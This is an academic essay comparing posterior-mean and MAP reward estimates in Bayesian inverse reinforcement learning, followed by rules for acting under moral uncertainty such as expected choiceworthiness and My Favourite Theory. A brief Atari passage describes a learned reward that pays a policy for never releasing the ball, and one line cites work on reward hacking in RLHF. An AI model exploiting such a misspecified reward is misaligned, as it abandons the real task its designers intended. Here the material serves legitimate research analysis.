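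The peaks, unlike the means, stay at 0.1 and 1, the true values, so MAP would have given the right answer here without any demonstrations. The example shows that using a prior's mean can lead to a different action than using its peak, but it can't show that MAP learns better from an expert.

The uniform prior is a fairer test, and MAP succeeds on it for a different reason. A higher reward in the last state and a lower one in the first both make the expert's choices more probable, so the MAP reward is at the corner of the permitted range, with 0 for the first state and 1 for the last. The mean averages over the whole square, and only about 13% of the square lies on the right side of the line. The mean would be the correct response to weak evidence if the designer really believed that prior. But if the designer chose it for lack of anything better, most of the square represents reward functions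 nobody had in mind. I think this is the best version of Choi and Kim's argument, though it is more about careless priors than about averages.

In Choi and Kim's mathematics, the reward functions that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such functions satisfies them too. The mean can therefore contradict the expert only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert erred. It does so in the chain because the model assumes an expert who sometimes slips. If the expert never slips, a designer can build that into the likelihood, and the policy for the mean reward will then agree with the expert wherever the expert acted.

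MAP has no such guarantee in that setting. For example, suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, whose rewards have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. A faultless expert always picks a, which rules out every pair of rewards in which b is higher. The remaining pair with the highest probability density is 0 for both actions. This is the same all-zero reward function that troubled Ng and Russell, and it gives the agent no reason to copy the expert. The posterior means are about 0.56 for a and −0.56 for b, so an agent that maximizes the mean reward correctly picks a.

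### The gridworlds and the racetrack

Choi and Kim also compared the two rules on square grids divided into regions, with one reward weight per region. Moves failed 30% of the time, and the learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps each. They computed the mean reward by sampling and the MAP reward with a gradient method, using the same prior and the same model of the expert for both. "Loss" below is the value lost under the true reward, and "weight error" is the distance between the learned and true weights.

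| Grid and number of weights | Prior | Loss, mean | Loss, MAP | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24, 36 | Uniform | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| 24 by 24, 144 | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| 32 by 32, 64 | Uniform | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| 32 by 32, 256 | Uniform | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |
| 24 by 24, 36 | Gaussian | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
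| 24 by 24, 144 | Gaussian | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 32 by 32, 64 | Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 32 by 32, 256 | Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |

Choi and Kim's results don't support their claim that MAP is consistently better on both measures. MAP has the lower loss in seven of the eight rows. The exception is the 32 by 32 grid with 64 weights and a uniform prior, where the mean loses 0.35 and MAP loses 1.63. In all four rows with a uniform prior, the mean is closer to the true weights, although it produces the worse policy in three of them. Doubling every weight changes the distance a great deal without changing the best policy, so distance between weights is a poor measure of how well an agent will act.

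The posterior mean's losses in every Gaussian row are harder to explain. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same Gaussian they used as the prior, so the prior was correct. Ramachandran and Amir noted that the posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and it also gives the best policy on average. If the model of the expert is correct too, an exact posterior mean should lose on either measure only by chance.

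Three things could account for this. The simulated expert acted optimally while the model assumed occasional mistakes, so the likelihood was somewhat wrong. Each figure averages only ten sets of training data. The sampler may not have reached the true mean. In Choi and Kim's timing plots, it takes far longer to settle than the gradient method, and they give no sampling results for the largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 weights. The gradient method isn't exact either, since it can stop at a local peak. So the table compares two approximations under a slightly wrong model. A practitioner with limited computing resources might still reasonably count the result in MAP's favor.

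The gap in behaviour was easier to see on a simulated racetrack. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and driving fast at 0.1. Both methods overestimated the weight on speed, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in about 25 and the mean policy in about 33. The mean policy took longest because it spent more time going fast on the track. For an expert who preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the right behaviour. The prior helped MAP here too, because its peak for the goal weight was at the true value of 1, and MAP returned 1.00.

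Choi and Kim also showed that five earlier methods, including a version of Ng and Russell's, are MAP estimation with a suitable prior and likelihood. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it gives little reason to prefer MAP, because almost any rule that maximises a measure of fit minus a penalty can be rewritten as MAP estimation.

### What a peak leaves out

MAP does not account for stakes, as the four-option example showed, or for how much probability lies near the peak. Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to a reward between 0 and 0.9 and 10% to a reward between 0.90 and 0.91, spread evenly within each interval. The density is 1 over the wide interval and 10 over the narrow one, so MAP puts the reward at about 0.9, although the agent is 90% sure that it is lower. The mean is about 0.50.

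Ramachandran and Amir expected posteriors over rewards to have several peaks, and warned that the highest peak would then represent the posterior poorly. They describe an expert whose behaviour keeps leading back to the same few states. A high reward on any one of three states could explain this behaviour. Acting on the most probable reward (MAP) commits the agent to one explanation, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

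Another fault of MAP is that the most probable reward can change when the agent describes the same beliefs on a different scale. Suppose the logarithm of an unknown reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of the logarithm peaks at 0, which corresponds to a reward of 1, but the density of the reward itself peaks at about 0.37. If a safe alternative gives a reward of 0.7, an agent using MAP should take the risk according to the first density and refuse it according to the second. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives the general formula, in which a change of coordinates multiplies the density by a stretching factor, and the peak can move whenever that factor varies.

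This can happen in reward inference. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) work mainly with Q-values, the best return available after each action, because getting rewards from Q-values takes much less computation than the reverse. Each reward function has exactly one set of optimal Q-values, so both contain the same information. But equal changes in reward can produce unequal changes in Q-values. In the two-room robot example, raising the reward for staying in room 1 by 0.01 raises the Q-value of staying by 0.1 if the robot will stay for ever, but by only 0.01 if it will leave at the next step. A reward function that favours staying can therefore have twice the density of one that favours moving when the agent uses rewards, but only a fifth of the density when it uses Q-values.

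*Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out that estimates based on posterior expectations also change under such transformations. In the example, averaging the logarithm and converting back gives 1, while averaging the reward gives 1.65. For planning, the reward is the right quantity to average because a policy's value is linear in it. There is no comparable reason to prefer one set of coordinates when looking for a peak.

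There are ways to keep the most probable reward from depending on the coordinates used to describe it. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) uses geometry to define a version of MAP that stays the same in all coordinates. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* suggests dividing the range into meaningful cells, which makes the most probable cell well defined, though someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. Maximum likelihood avoids the problem because it uses no prior density, which would change with the coordinates. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are therefore the same in any coordinates, but the method matches MAP with a flat prior only in some of them.

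### When only the right answer pays

MAP is the correct rule for some tasks. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard result that if a guess earns 1 for being exactly right and 0 otherwise, even for a near miss, the best guess is the most probable value. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a game of this kind, in which a player gathers evidence about four buttons and then names the biased one. Choosing the most probable button, both when sampling and at the end, is the best possible strategy in that game and succeeds 67.8% of the time on average.

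Even this justification needs care for continuous quantities, where the chance of being exactly right is zero. Textbooks instead reward any guess within a small distance of the truth, then shrink that distance. The best guess is supposed to approach the mode, but Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, constructed a continuous density for which it doesn't. The density has a sharp spike at its highest point and a series of slightly lower plateaus elsewhere. However small the permitted distance, some plateau captures more probability than the spike. They also give a condition on the density that restores the textbook result, so their example is a reason to be careful with unusual posteriors, but not to drop MAP everywhere.

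A slightly wrong reward function can still produce exactly the right policy, and two equally wrong ones can lead to very different amounts of harm. Acting on a reward function is therefore seldom like naming the biased button, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

The most probable (MAP) reward can also be easier to compute than the mean. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that when the prior is Gaussian and the observed behaviour imposes linear constraints, finding the MAP reward is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. Computing the mean of the same posterior usually requires sampling.

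### Mean and MAP policies on Atari games

Sampling has become much faster for some problems. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a method called Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations using the Bradley–Terry model. A network first learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers. The method then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so only 64 weights remain uncertain. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, while standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours to draw one.

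They trained agents on the mean reward and on the MAP reward in five Atari games, without showing them the score. The learner had 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the work, made the same comparison. Both papers also list results for T-REX, an older method that finds only a maximum-likelihood reward. The figures are average game scores.

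| Game | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

In the 2019 version, the most probable (MAP) reward led in four games out of five, while in the 2020 version the mean reward led in three. The result for Enduro, a driving game, reversed completely. Between the versions, the researchers changed how they trained the network, how they scaled the weights and how many samples they drew. These changes evidently mattered more than the choice between the mean and MAP rewards. The T-REX results support the same reading. T-REX also looks for a best-fitting reward, but it fits the whole network, and it scored more than four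 times as much in Enduro as the 2020 MAP agent.

The agents also seem not to have maximised the rewards they were given. In the 2019 Breakout test, Brown and Niekum estimated each policy's average return over the posterior. The policy trained on the mean reward should have had the highest return, but it got 88, against 2,030 for the MAP policy. A policy that never released the ball got 6,256, though it scored zero in the real game. The learned reward added a little for every moment the game continued, and doing nothing made the game last until the emulator stopped it. Part of the gap may come from discounting during training. Still, a stronger optimiser trained on this mean reward might have learned to do nothing.

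That is a failure of the posterior, and acting on the most probable reward (MAP) would not reliably avoid it. The posterior's spread was a better warning sign. In Beam Rider, the 2020 posterior predicted an average return of 102.5 for doing nothing, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents. But the 5th percentile was −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for that agent.

A low 5th percentile can also be a false warning. In Breakout, the MAP policy's 5th-percentile predicted score was −370, but it actually scored about 401, far above any demonstration. Brown and colleagues then added one run of the MAP policy, ranked above the demonstrations, and one run of doing nothing, ranked below them. The MAP policy's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the predicted average for doing nothing fell from 41 to −5. These two well-chosen comparisons helped more here than switching between the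 mean and the mode.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on learning from demonstrations mostly still plans with the posterior mean reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the optimal policy for that mean by default, and also considers the stricter aim of finding a policy whose return is, with high probability, within a set distance of the best. Bajgar and colleagues also derive policies from the posterior mean, and use the uncertainty separately to make policies more cautious or to choose which demonstration to request next. They object to single estimates because the same behaviour can fit several rewards, and a limited set of demonstrations leaves further doubt. Mandyam, Li and colleagues raised both objections earlier in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

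In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) approximate the posterior mean without writing down a posterior. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and penalise the squared error of its predictions. The average reward given the behaviour minimises that error, so with enough data the network learns the posterior mean. They prove that the method approaches the best achievable policy as data grows, provided that people behave in deployment as they did in the training examples. The method doesn't need a formula for human mistakes, whereas both columns of Choi and Kim's table were vulnerable to errors in that formula. It does need a dataset in which the true rewards are already known.

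For language models, researchers have more often kept the fitted reward model and added an estimate of its uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* places a Gaussian distribution around the MAP model's score for each answer. A Gaussian's mean is also its peak, so averaging over this posterior gives the same score as the ordinary reward model. The uncertainty estimate can change which answer the agent chooses only if the agent also uses the distribution's width, for example by subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores.

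## Should one maximise expected choiceworthiness or follow the most credible moral theory?

If the moral theories an agent takes seriously share a scale, the case for maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is much stronger than the case for following the most credible theory. The choice is harder without a shared scale, because MEC then needs an exchange rate between theories that nobody knows how to justify, while rules that don't need one can lead the agent to choose plans that are worse than an alternative according to every theory it takes seriously.

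### Three rules

Write pᵢ for the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. MEC chooses the option with the highest value of

EC(A) = Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(A)

An option is permissible according to a theory if the theory ranks no other option higher. My Favourite Theory means choosing any option that is permissible according to the theory with the highest credence. My Favourite Option means choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which is the one permitted by theories with the highest total credence.

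MacAskill and colleagues call the option one should choose under uncertainty "appropriate" rather than "right". One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the decision-maker's beliefs would prefer it. They need a separate word because the appropriate option can be one that every theory counts as wrong, as a case below shows.

In the four-option example, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select A, which has a 0.5 chance of being best. The two rules select different options when several theories with lower credence agree. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing, and 0.3 in each of two slightly different versions of utilitarianism that require it.

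| Option | Non-consequentialism (0.4) | Utilitarianism 1 (0.3) | Utilitarianism 2 (0.3) | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save ten | Wrong | Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Refrain | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |

Sophie refrains under My Favourite Theory, although refraining has only a 0.4 chance of being right, and kills under My Favourite Option. What she should do under MEC depends on how much is at stake. If killing is 10 points worse than refraining on the first theory and 5 points better on the other two, its average advantage is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 5 = −1, so she should refrain.

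### The case for averaging

Sophie's example also shows why MacAskill and colleagues think My Favourite Theory fails. If she had not yet noticed the difference between the two versions of utilitarianism, she would have given utilitarianism a credence of 0.6, and My Favourite Theory would have required her to kill. Learning of a subtle distinction that has no bearing on this decision reverses the verdict. The other two rules give the same verdict either way, because the two versions' credences of 0.3 add up to 0.6.

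Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain that they will never face a choice on which the two disagree. This removes the arbitrariness but splits credence very finely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Because she doesn't know exactly how much more, her credence is divided among 98 versions with 1% each, while utilitarianism has 2%. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution of some resource, and utilitarianism favours an unequal one with a slightly larger total. Under My Favourite Theory, Tracy should choose the unequal distribution, because utilitarianism has more of her credence than any single version of prioritarianism.

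Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. If the complaint is that Tracy will probably do wrong, it assumes something like My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If the complaint is that the 98 versions belong together, then there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. The logic of this second point is fair, but nobody has supplied the grouping principle that a defender of My Favourite Theory would need. If the extra weight for the worse off can take any value in a range, the "most credible" version can also depend on how someone chose to describe the range, just as a MAP reward can.

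MacAskill and colleagues' second argument concerns stakes. A doctor, Susan, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Anne would survive with a welfare of 50 if she got the whole dose, and Charlotte with 100 if she got it instead. Splitting the dose would leave each with 49. Susan is sure that welfare should be added up, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or as much as a human's.

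| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option will ever select it. Yet it is clearly the sensible choice, and not only at even odds. On these numbers, splitting has the highest average whenever Susan's credence that chimpanzees count for nothing is between about 4% and 98%.

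The case is also unusually favourable to MEC because both views measure welfare in the same units, which makes the 98 and the 49 comparable. It shows that a good rule must weigh stakes when they are comparable, but leaves open what to do when they are not.

Their third argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. People use the same decision theory for the weather, elections and share prices, and it would be odd if moral questions alone needed another. It can make sense to give moral truths probabilities even if, unlike tomorrow's weather, they could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7.

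Another example strengthens the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. Someone is sure that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to use considerable resources to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre, and it does seem so.

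The analogy between moral and factual uncertainty implies that both should get the same treatment, but not that the treatment should be a plain average. MacAskill and colleagues say that if the right theory for factual uncertainty gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the theory for moral uncertainty should too. They also apply MEC only to theories that measure differences in choiceworthiness and share a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to moral uncertainty.

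### Two complaints about MEC

Some critics find MEC too demanding. Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor. Even readers who reject his argument should give it some credence, and nobody thinks giving is forbidden. Giving therefore seems better on one view and worse on none, so MEC would require it however small that credence is.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that the critics count the same consideration twice. If a theory's demands are a reason to doubt it, they have already lowered its credence and should not also count against the decision rule. They add that someone who rejects Singer's view may think it better, all things considered, to spend the money on herself or her family. Giving is then worse on that view, so whether she should give depends on how likely she thinks Singer is to be right. The second reply answers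 more of the objection, because it removes the example's alarming implication that any credence in Singer's view would be enough to require giving.

A different objection concerns public decisions. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel (2025) calls MEC probably the best established proposal for moral uncertainty, but argues against using it to decide what risks to impose on people. The example, which uses invented scores, is a government choosing a pandemic policy.

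| Policy | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

MEC selects the full lockdown. But if the libertarian score for no lockdown were 90 instead of 60, no lockdown would average 32 and win, and libertarianism gives no basis for choosing between the two scores. Van de Poel also objects that a government owes citizens moral reasons for such a policy, and that a weighted average does not supply any. That seems too strong, since an official could explain that the policy protects the vulnerable and sacrifices less on other moral views than the alternatives would, though the scores themselves would be harder to defend.

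### Consistency without comparing theories

The main reason to consider My Favourite Theory is the lack of an exchange rate between different theories' values. Gustafsson illustrates the difficulty with total and average utilitarianism. Suppose one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being. In a large population, almost any act changes the total far more than the average, so the average view would hardly ever affect the decision. Any other rate seems arbitrary. My Favourite Theory needs no rate because it never compares values across theories.

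My Favourite Option doesn't need one either, but it can send an agent round in circles. Suppose that three theories rank three options as follows:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.4 | A, then B, then C |
| T2 | 0.3 | B, then C, then A |
| T3 | 0.3 | C, then A, then B |

An agent that holds A and can swap it for C should do so, since C is better with probability 0.6. It should then swap C for B, and B for A, since each of these swaps is an improvement with probability 0.7. If every swap also involves a small loss according to all three theories, the agent ends up with A again, but worse off by three losses. Philosophers call this a value pump. The cycle is the voting paradox in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

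Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory by arguing that it avoids such traps without comparing theories. An agent that follows T1 keeps A and refuses every swap. More generally, its choices over time are as consistent as the theory it follows. Gustafsson and Torpman also fixed two smaller problems. If the favourite theory ranks options equally, the agent uses its second favourite to choose between them, which avoids needless moral risk. If two theories tie as most credible, the agent follows one that it has not violated more recently than the other. Without this rule, someone evenly split between two views of abortion might sabotage a clinic on Wednesday under one view and punish himself for it on Thursday under the other.

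All this assumes that the agent keeps the same favourite. An agent that learns may not.

### Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory

In his later paper, Gustafsson argues against the rule he had defended. He considers an agent who has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and knows that a new argument for one of them is about to appear. The argument will raise the agent's credence in the theory it supports to, say, 0.6. The agent will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a gamble, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.

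Under My Favourite Theory, the agent will take the gamble whichever way the news goes, because its favourite at the time will rank 5 above 4. Now assume that T1 is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the argument supports T1 is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6. Measured by T1, the plan of always gambling is worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

The case is symmetrical, so the plan is also worth 3.4 measured by T2. Always playing safe is worth 4 on either theory.

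| Plan | Value if T1 is true | Value if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always play safe | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gamble only if the argument supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Gamble only if the argument supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

My Favourite Theory thus commits the agent to a plan that the agent knows is worse than another available plan, whichever theory is true. This result doesn't require comparing T1's units with T2's, because each column assumes that one theory is correct and uses only its values. In general, if the argument raises credence in the favoured theory by ε, always gambling is worth 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is less than 0.25.

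Gustafsson gives a second version of the example to address the possible objection that the first is rigged, because the gamble on offer always suits the theory that has just gained support. In the second version, a separate chance event decides which gamble the agent faces. The safe option is worth 6 and the gambles pay 7 or 1. An agent who follows My Favourite Theory now gambles only when the gamble suits their current favourite, for an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory. Always playing safe gives 6, which is better as long as ε is below one third.

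The agent could avoid always gambling by settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it, because neither theory recommends always gambling from the starting point. But it would then have to disregard the new moral argument when it arrived, and Gustafsson sees no reason why the agent's opinions at one moment should bind it later. The result does not depend on anything specific to morality. A machine that recalculates its MAP reward after each batch of data, and always acts on the latest one, can suffer the same kind of loss.

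The argument extends to every rule that avoids comparing theories. My Favourite Option recommends the gamble each time, since the gamble is right with probability 0.6. The Borda rule, a voting method, scores each option by its rank under each theory and adds up the scores, weighted by credence. In van de Poel's example it selects the partial lockdown, which two theories rank second and one ranks first. With only two options, though, it picks whichever is favoured by theories with more total credence. In Gustafsson's case the gamble scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe option −0.2.

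Variance normalisation, which rescales the theories so that their scores have the same variance, does no better. With two options, this makes the gap between them the same under both theories. The gap of 1 between 5 and 4 then counts as much as the gap of 3 between 4 and 1, so the more credible theory determines the choice.

Gustafsson thinks this is unavoidable. Without comparisons between theories, the agent knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so it seems to have no alternative to following the more credible one. One way to avoid this is to rescale the theories over a wider set of options than those currently available. If the set includes every possible option, a theory such as total utilitarianism has no best or worst option to fix its scale. If it includes only the options in the original plan, the agent's choice depends on possibilities that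 are no longer open to it.

MEC avoids the trap as long as the agent keeps its exchange rate fixed, even if the rate is a poor one. This is because a plan that is worse than another on every theory also has a lower weighted average, whatever the positive weights. At a one-to-one rate, the gamble averages 3.4 and the agent plays safe. If the agent counts one unit of T2 as ten units of T1, it gambles only when the argument supports T2. That plan is worth 2.8 on T1 and 4.6 on T2, which may be unfair to T1 but is not worse on both theories than playing safe.

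The weights are still arbitrary. Gustafsson argues that even a universal scale of moral value would not help, because two versions of utilitarianism could differ only in how large they make every value, and no argument for utilitarianism favours one over the other. He concludes that MEC might still be the best approach, but leaves open whether rational people must be certain about morality. For anyone who remains uncertain, the choice is between MEC, whose advice depends on unsupported weights, and following the most credible theory, which can guarantee an avoidable loss. The first fault seems easier to accept, especially for a designer who can state the weights openly and test how much the advice depends on them.

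### Should moral doubt guide action at all?

The externalists of the first section reject all three rules. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, holds that moral recklessness is not a kind of wrong. In one of his examples, Carla puts a powder in a cake without being sure that it is harmless, which is an unjustified risk even if the powder turns out to be sweetener. Martha eats meat, thinking that it is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson holds that she does nothing wrong unless eating meat really is wrong. His reason is the first section's complaint about caring for rightness as such, which philosophers call moral fetishism. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues against this view and notes that Brian Hedden has also endorsed it. Hedden has questioned the formula as well, because it may not be possible to express every moral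 theory in a single kind of value function.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about the suffering of animals and about whether she is acting wrongly. If she cared only about the features she now believes to matter, she would have no reason to change her concerns when she discovered a moral mistake. They also point out that Weatherson accepts some moral caution, since he allows that a person may decline to do something because it might be cowardly. But a person can be unsure whether a trait such as machismo is a virtue or a vice, and avoiding an act for that reason is already a response to moral uncertainty.

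Weatherson also argues by analogy with self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that seeing beauty is good for people even when they don't enjoy it. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. He concludes that we need not hedge against uncertainty about what is good for us, and that moral uncertainty should be no different. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that the example works because Bob would have to spend a dull hour in the gallery. If he instead had two equally long and easy routes home, one of them past great buildings, they think he should take that one. Many people would probably say that the choice of route doesn't matter, so neither side's case is as strong here as it claims.

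A stronger objection to the view that Susan should simply do what the true moral theory requires is that it cannot explain why she should pay for information. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, setting out the views on chimpanzees that she will reach after long reflection. Buying the letter seems obviously sensible. But whichever view of chimpanzees is true, the best option according to that view is to give the whole dose to the right patient at once and keep the $5.

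Harman argues that moral ignorance does not excuse wrongdoing, because a person who believes a wrong act is required cares too little about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was sure he was right. But Susan has examined all the evidence she could get and acted to avoid a grave wrong. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field uses cases with the same structure as Susan's to argue that the apparent differences between moral and factual uncertainty can be explained away.

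Part of the disagreement may be about what "ought" means. MacAskill and colleagues offer two readings of their "ought": it could refer to a second level of morality, or to what is rational for people who care about doing right. On the second reading, Weatherson could agree that Martha's dinner is a poor choice by her own standards and still deny that she has wronged anyone.

### Whose values go into the formula?

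The appeal to rationality raises a further problem, because ordinary decision theory averages how much the agent wants each outcome, whereas MEC averages how highly each theory ranks it. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces three standard difficulties to this difference: some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, give no numbers to average; others give numbers with no common unit; and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the decision even when the agent has very little credence in it, which is called swamping or fanaticism.

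Makins's example is a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in a utilitarian theory, on which giving to a malaria charity has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and helping close relatives has 10. The winner has credence 0.6 in a theory of family duty, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The credence-weighted averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) favours the charity, although the winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true.

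Makins keeps the average but changes what goes into it:

ED(A) = Σ pᵢ × d(A given Tᵢ)

Here d(A given Tᵢ) is how much the agent wants option A when supposing that Tᵢ is true. Suppose that when the winner imagines utilitarianism is true, their desire to help the charity has a strength of 70 and their desire to help the family has a strength of 40. When they imagine the family theory is true, the strengths are 30 for the charity and 80 for the family. These figures are invented, but they all measure one person's desires. The average is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46 for the charity and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64 for the family, so the winner should help the family.

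This deals with all three difficulties. A person can imagine that lying is forbidden and feel how much that would matter to her, even if the commandment doesn't put a number on how wrong lying is. Her desires share a common scale because they are all hers. A theory with vast stakes need not outweigh all the others, because she may not care about its claims in proportion to their size. Makins accepts that one theory will still outweigh the others for someone whose desires really are that extreme, but sees nothing wrong with that.

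The drawback is that the rule no longer specifies how much people should care about each moral theory. A selfish person who would hardly be moved by any of them can follow it perfectly. Makins accepts this too, because the rule is about choosing means to one's ends and leaves other people free to criticise the ends. This position is consistent, but it offers little help to the person MacAskill and colleagues had in mind, who wants to care about each theory exactly as much as it deserves. To specify her desires, she must first decide how the stakes of one theory compare with those of another, which is the original problem. A designer who has to write the desires into a machine faces the same problem.

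### When the weights depend on the option

So far each theory has had one credence for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that an artificial agent should instead adjust the credences to its circumstances, and do so separately for each action. They treat a theory's credence as the share of people who endorse it. But people usually endorse theories in simplified scenarios where the consequences are known. A real machine may have to predict consequences with little time or computing power, and they think it should then give less weight to theories that depend on those predictions.

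Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. It has time to save only one of two rooms. The left holds insulin that many patients will need if the blockade continues, and the right holds an unconscious patient. FROBO has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges every act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, under which it should follow simple rules where they apply and calculate consequences elsewhere. The rule "save lives wherever possible" covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin.

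FROBO is bad at calculating consequences, so it multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever the theory's verdict depends on such a calculation. It then rescales the credences for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both verdicts depend on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only act utilitarianism's verdict does. Its credence is multiplied down to 0.06 while the other theory's stays at 0.4, and rescaling turns these into about 0.13 and 0.87.

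| Theory | Credence, left room | Value, left room | Credence, right room | Value, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet FROBO goes right under MEC. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can violate the principle under this way of adjusting credences and under a more cautious one, which caps each credence at its lowest multiplier before rescaling. In this example, the cautious method gives 2.5 for the left room and 2.4 for the right, so there is no violation.

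They regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments with low admission rates. Similarly, FROBO judges the right room mostly by the theory that gives high numbers to both rooms. But the comparison seems to count against following the overall figure, because the rates within departments were the better guide to how Berkeley treated women. The equivalent here is the verdict of each theory, and each theory favours the left room.

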